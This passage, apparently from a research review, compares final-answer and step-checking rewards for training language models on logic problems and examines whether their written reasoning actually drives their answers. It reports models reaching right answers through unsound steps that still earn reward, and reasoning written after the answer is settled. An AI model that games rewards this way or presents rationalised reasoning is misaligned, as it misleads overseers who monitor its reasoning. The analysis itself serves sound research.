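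*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the difference. It proves that training on final answers converges on the correct intermediate steps when those steps are sufficiently more likely than others to lead to the right answer. The number of training iterations then grows with the square of the length of the reasoning. Otherwise, training may settle on wrong steps that still earn the reward. This seems to have happened on ProverQA, where the model trained on final answers reached the right answer in at least 89% of its unsound responses to hard problems.

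The prompts may also account for some of the 54-point gap. The printed prompt for the final-answer model gives the premises only in English and offers "uncertain" as a third option, although Chen and colleagues had removed all problems with that answer. The PRoSFI prompt gives a formula beside every premise and offers only "true" and "false". A model given `community_oriented` and `selfless` as separate symbols is less likely to confuse them. However, according to the paper's main text, the final-answer model also received its problems in formal language, so the printed example may not match what the researchers ran.

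### What the judge's audit covers

To test the judge, Chen and colleagues read ten outputs from each model by hand.

| Finding | Final-answer reward | PRoSFI |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid deduction | 8 | 5 |
| Misread premise | 1 | 0 |
| Minor slip only | 0 | 2 |
| No error | 1 | 3 |

One of the minor slips was an unnecessary premise, and the other was a misnamed inference rule. Chen and colleagues agreed with all of the judge's verdicts on the final-answer model but called the judge slightly too strict on PRoSFI, presumably because it rejected the two responses with these slips.

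If so, the judge accepted three of the ten PRoSFI outputs. At its overall acceptance rate of 76% on the hard problems, a random sample of ten would contain three or fewer acceptances only about 0.3% of the time, compared with about 9% at the extra-hard rate of 56%. Perhaps the researchers picked outputs from harder problems or looked for failures. The paper doesn't explain how they chose them.

The audit therefore mostly tests the judge's rejections, which hold up well. It includes only about four acceptances, three of them for PRoSFI. PRoSFI's high score depends on acceptances, and a judge might be too lenient with reasoning that cites premises by number and names a rule at every step. A judge that was wrong in 40% of its acceptances would still get four in a row right 13% of the time.

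Even an error rate that high would not reverse the result. If 40% of the PRoSFI responses that the judge accepted were unsound, about 46% of all PRoSFI responses to hard problems would still be sound, roughly twice the final-answer model's 22%. PRoSFI therefore probably does produce sound reasoning more often, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

#### Does the full reward pick out sound responses?

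The experiments described so far compare models after training. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the prover's verdict identifies which of a single model's responses are sound. Among PRoSFI's outputs, judged soundness correlated much more strongly with earning the full reward than with having the right answer.

Part of this contrast is arithmetic. Judged soundness requires a right answer, so two percentages fix the correlation between them. If $a$ is the share of responses with a right answer and $s$ the share that are right and judged sound, the correlation is

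$$r = \sqrt{\frac{s\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-s)}}$$

On this measure, where 1 is a perfect match, the PRoSFI model scores 0.49 on the hard set and 0.33 on the extra-hard set, while the final-answer model scores only 0.16 and 0.14. When more than nine in ten answers are right, checking the final answer does little to distinguish sound responses from unsound ones, so almost any reasonable check of the steps would have done better. Final-answer checks would compare better with step checks on problems the model often gets wrong.

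Chen and colleagues also used the prover's verdicts to choose among responses. For each problem, they sampled several responses from the PRoSFI model and chose one that the prover had fully verified, or used the most common answer if there was none. Judged soundness rose steadily with the number of samples on both test sets, which is good evidence that the prover's verdicts largely match the judge's. Taking more samples from the final-answer model and voting on the answer didn't improve soundness, because a vote can't distinguish sound from unsound reasoning that leads to the same answer.

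### The rerun by Zhang and colleagues

Chen and colleagues had not released their code, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt PRoSFI from the paper's description. In their version, both models receive formal premises and write the same kind of step list, which removes the differences in prompt and layout. The test used 681 ProverQA problems, 199 of them hard, with three responses to each. The table shows averages over three seeds.

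| Model and problems | Reward | Right (%) | Step verification rate (%) | Rule verification rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all | Final answer | 47.28 | 68.09 | 12.50 |
| | PRoSFI | 59.57 | 62.59 | 15.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Final answer | 23.45 | 48.85 | 6.03 |
| | PRoSFI | 38.61 | 47.84 | 8.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, all | Final answer | 96.08 | 94.22 | 82.23 |
| | PRoSFI | 96.23 | 95.13 | 89.28 |
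| Qwen3-8B, hard | Final answer | 90.28 | 91.06 | 73.26 |
| | PRoSFI | 92.13 | 92.88 | 84.92 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, PRoSFI gives more correct answers but a lower share of entailed steps. Most of that gap comes from the easier problems, and on the hard ones the two rewards differ by only a point. With Qwen3-8B, PRoSFI leads on every measure in the table, though only by a point or two except in the use of rules.

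Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B had a step verification rate of 67.64% and a rule verification rate of 18.91%. Neither reward raised the step rate by more than half a point, and both lowered the rule rate. The lower rule rate may not mean that the logic got worse. The rule check requires rule names from a fixed list, but neither reward checks which rule a step names, so both trained models could have drifted away from that list.

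Zhang and colleagues' own method, Proof-R1, did better on both measures, reaching 70.17% and 41.19% with Qwen2.5-7B, and 96.56% and 94.36% with Qwen3-8B. But its reward includes the same entailment and rule checks that produce these scores, which accounts for some of its lead. With Qwen2.5-7B, training more than doubled the rule verification rate but raised the share of entailed steps only 2.5 points above the untrained model, so the model improved much more at naming its inferences than at making valid ones.

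### Why the two comparisons disagree

The most striking difference between the two papers is in accuracy. Final-answer training brought the same base model to 91% on hard problems in the original experiment and to 23% in Zhang and colleagues' rerun. Zhang and colleagues let the model answer "uncertain", but they define the right answer as one that the premises entail, so "uncertain" seems never to be right. If so, guessing at random between "true" and "false" would have scored higher than both their final-answer model and their PRoSFI model.

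The rerun used much less training:

| | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 769 | about 2,900 |
| Passes through the problems | about 80 | 3 |
| Responses generated in training | about 490,000 | about 70,000 |

Some of these figures are inferred from the published settings, assuming the batch size counts problems. Zhang and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters (low-rank adaptation), while Chen and colleagues mention no such restriction. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rerun therefore compares two models that had barely learned the task. It is weak evidence about what step checks do once training succeeds, though it shows that the original gains don't appear under every reasonable setup.

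Weak models are also unlikely to earn PRoSFI's full reward. If each step passes 48% of the time, as on the hard problems, and failures are independent, a five-step proof passes in full only 2.5% of the time. About four in five groups of eight responses would then contain no fully verified response, and in those groups PRoSFI trains the model almost exactly as a final-answer reward would. At Qwen3-8B's step pass rate of 93%, the same proof passes about 69% of the time. Real failures are not independent, but the difference is large enough to explain why step checks improved the steps of only the stronger model.

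Proof-R1, which credits each step separately, also improved stronger models' steps more. The step verification rate rose 4.6 points from 50% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 12.4 points from 83% for GLM-Z1-9B, a reasoning model.

The two papers also measure different things. Judged soundness is a share of responses, and the step verification rate is a share of steps, so they can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose one model always writes ten-step proofs with one bad step. Its step verification rate is 90%, but none of its proofs is sound. If another model gets every step right in half of its ten-step proofs and every step wrong in the rest, its rate is only 50%, but half of its proofs are sound. PRoSFI rewards proofs that are sound throughout, while the rerun mostly reports the share of steps that pass verification.

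The step rate also doesn't account for inferences that a proof leaves out. A proof with two easy valid steps followed by an unsupported leap to the answer scores 67%, although it establishes nothing about the question. On hard problems, the number of supporting steps in the final-answer model's proofs typically differed from the reference by a factor of 5.1, compared with 3.3 for PRoSFI. This measure doesn't show whether the proofs were too long or too short. If the final-answer model's proofs were mostly too short, its step rate overstates their validity.

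Each comparison also comes from the developers of the winning method. Chen and colleagues had more reason to tune PRoSFI than its baseline, and Zhang and colleagues had more reason to tune Proof-R1 than PRoSFI. The rerun is the closest to an independent replication, but it would need to match the original training budget and apply both measures to the same outputs to confirm or refute the original result.

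### Transfer to FOLIO and ProofWriter

A model might learn to satisfy a checker on one kind of problem without getting better at logic. Zhang and colleagues tested for wider improvement by evaluating models trained on ProverQA on two other datasets, FOLIO's human-written stories and ProofWriter's artificial problems. Each cell gives the figure before training and after Proof-R1.

| Test and model | Right (%) | Step verification rate (%) | Rule verification rate (%) |
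|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.67 → 62.75 | 68.97 → 69.30 | 15.04 → 28.47 |
| FOLIO, Qwen3-8B | 88.89 → 90.85 | 64.46 → 82.58 | 38.87 → 59.70 |
| ProofWriter, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.67 → 67.33 | 66.42 → 72.96 | 15.55 → 31.27 |
| ProofWriter, Qwen3-8B | 80.89 → 94.89 | 77.07 → 97.57 | 51.78 → 85.46 |

Qwen3-8B's steps improved a great deal on both datasets. The weaker model's steps improved only slightly on FOLIO, even though it got many more answers right.

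Reinforcement learning with step checks made the models' steps more valid on new problems, and practice with the layout probably isn't the main reason. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to imitate verified example proofs in the same layout, and this lowered the step verification rate in all four tests. For Qwen3-8B on ProofWriter, the rate fell from 77% to 65%.

FOLIO problems also require rules that the ProverQA training never used, such as chaining "all A are B" and "all B are C" into "all A are C". Zhang and colleagues added seven families of such rules to the prompt and to the checker. Qwen3-8B's steps that cited one of the new rules were entailed 86% of the time after Proof-R1 training, up from 63% before. This is the best sign so far that the training taught something more general than one dataset's inference patterns.

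However, the FOLIO test has only 51 problems, and Qwen3-8B's gain in accuracy is three responses out of 153. Some of the test's formulas may also be wrong, because the problems come from FOLIO's validation set, in which Brunello and colleagues found many errors. More importantly, the transfer tests include neither a model trained on final answers nor PRoSFI, so they can't show whether the step checks caused the improvement or whether reinforcement learning on right answers would have produced it too.

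### Mathematics and ordinary prose

All the results so far come from logic problems that come with formal premises. The closest comparison on mathematics, which uses no solver, is *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with worked solutions. Their step reward is the share of the model's calculations that match those in the reference solution, with a penalty for responses more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They measured accuracy on 1,319 problems and the validity of the reasoning on 45.

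| Reward | Right (%) | Valid reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.13 | 56 |
| Steps only | 63.73 | 22 |
| Final answer only | 53.75 | 40 |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.10 | 60 |

In the table, the model trained on the step reward alone was the most accurate but had the least valid reasoning, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the step reward led to higher step validity. Its solutions also differed most in length from the reference solutions, and it sometimes repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation. GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions in the model's responses.

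A response can contain every number in the reference solution and still contradict itself in the text between them, and this reward would not penalize the contradiction. Adding a small share of reward for the final answer seems to have helped, but with 45 questions the validity figures correspond to 10, 18 and 27 valid responses, so the gap between the mixed reward and the final-answer reward could be due to chance. The experiment shows that rewarding steps can make reasoning worse when the check doesn't measure whether the steps follow logically, but it doesn't test formal step checks.

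Other projects use formal tools on mathematics or ordinary prose but don't compare the validity of reasoning after training with formal step checks and after training on final answers. Cao and colleagues let their models call Z3 on mathematics and general questions, and they count right answers. On a sample of 500 mathematics problems, training on examples with solver checks gave 243 right answers, compared with 163 after training on prose. Xu and colleagues also mainly report accuracy for LogicReward. Feng and colleagues checked their trained model's reasoning with VeriCoT, the same tool that had selected the training data. No experiment described here has independent judges compare the validity of ordinary prose reasoning after the two kinds of training.

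### Whether the model relies on its steps

A model may settle on an answer early and then write a proof of it, so valid steps don't show how it reached the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

For the first measure, causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after $k$ tokens and make the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model then gives to its original answer, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens of reasoning. The score is

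$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. A score near zero means that the model would have given much the same answer without the reasoning.

The other measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning points clearly to an answer. The researchers delete the answer from the text and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can pass, and so can an invalid argument with a clear conclusion.

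Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with final-answer rewards on 40 tasks. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On one matrix-manipulation task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to vague plans. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning produced similar accuracy.

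Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 points during final-answer training. They planted mistakes in the reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activations. The classifiers' scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the mistakes became no easier to detect from the activations, even though the model's answers changed.

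When Yu and colleagues added rewards for causal importance and sufficiency to the final-answer reward, both measures improved and accuracy stayed about the same. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report a comparable test of their step lists. Monitoring how a model reaches its decisions, rather than just obtaining a proof, would require evidence that changing or removing the steps changes the answer.
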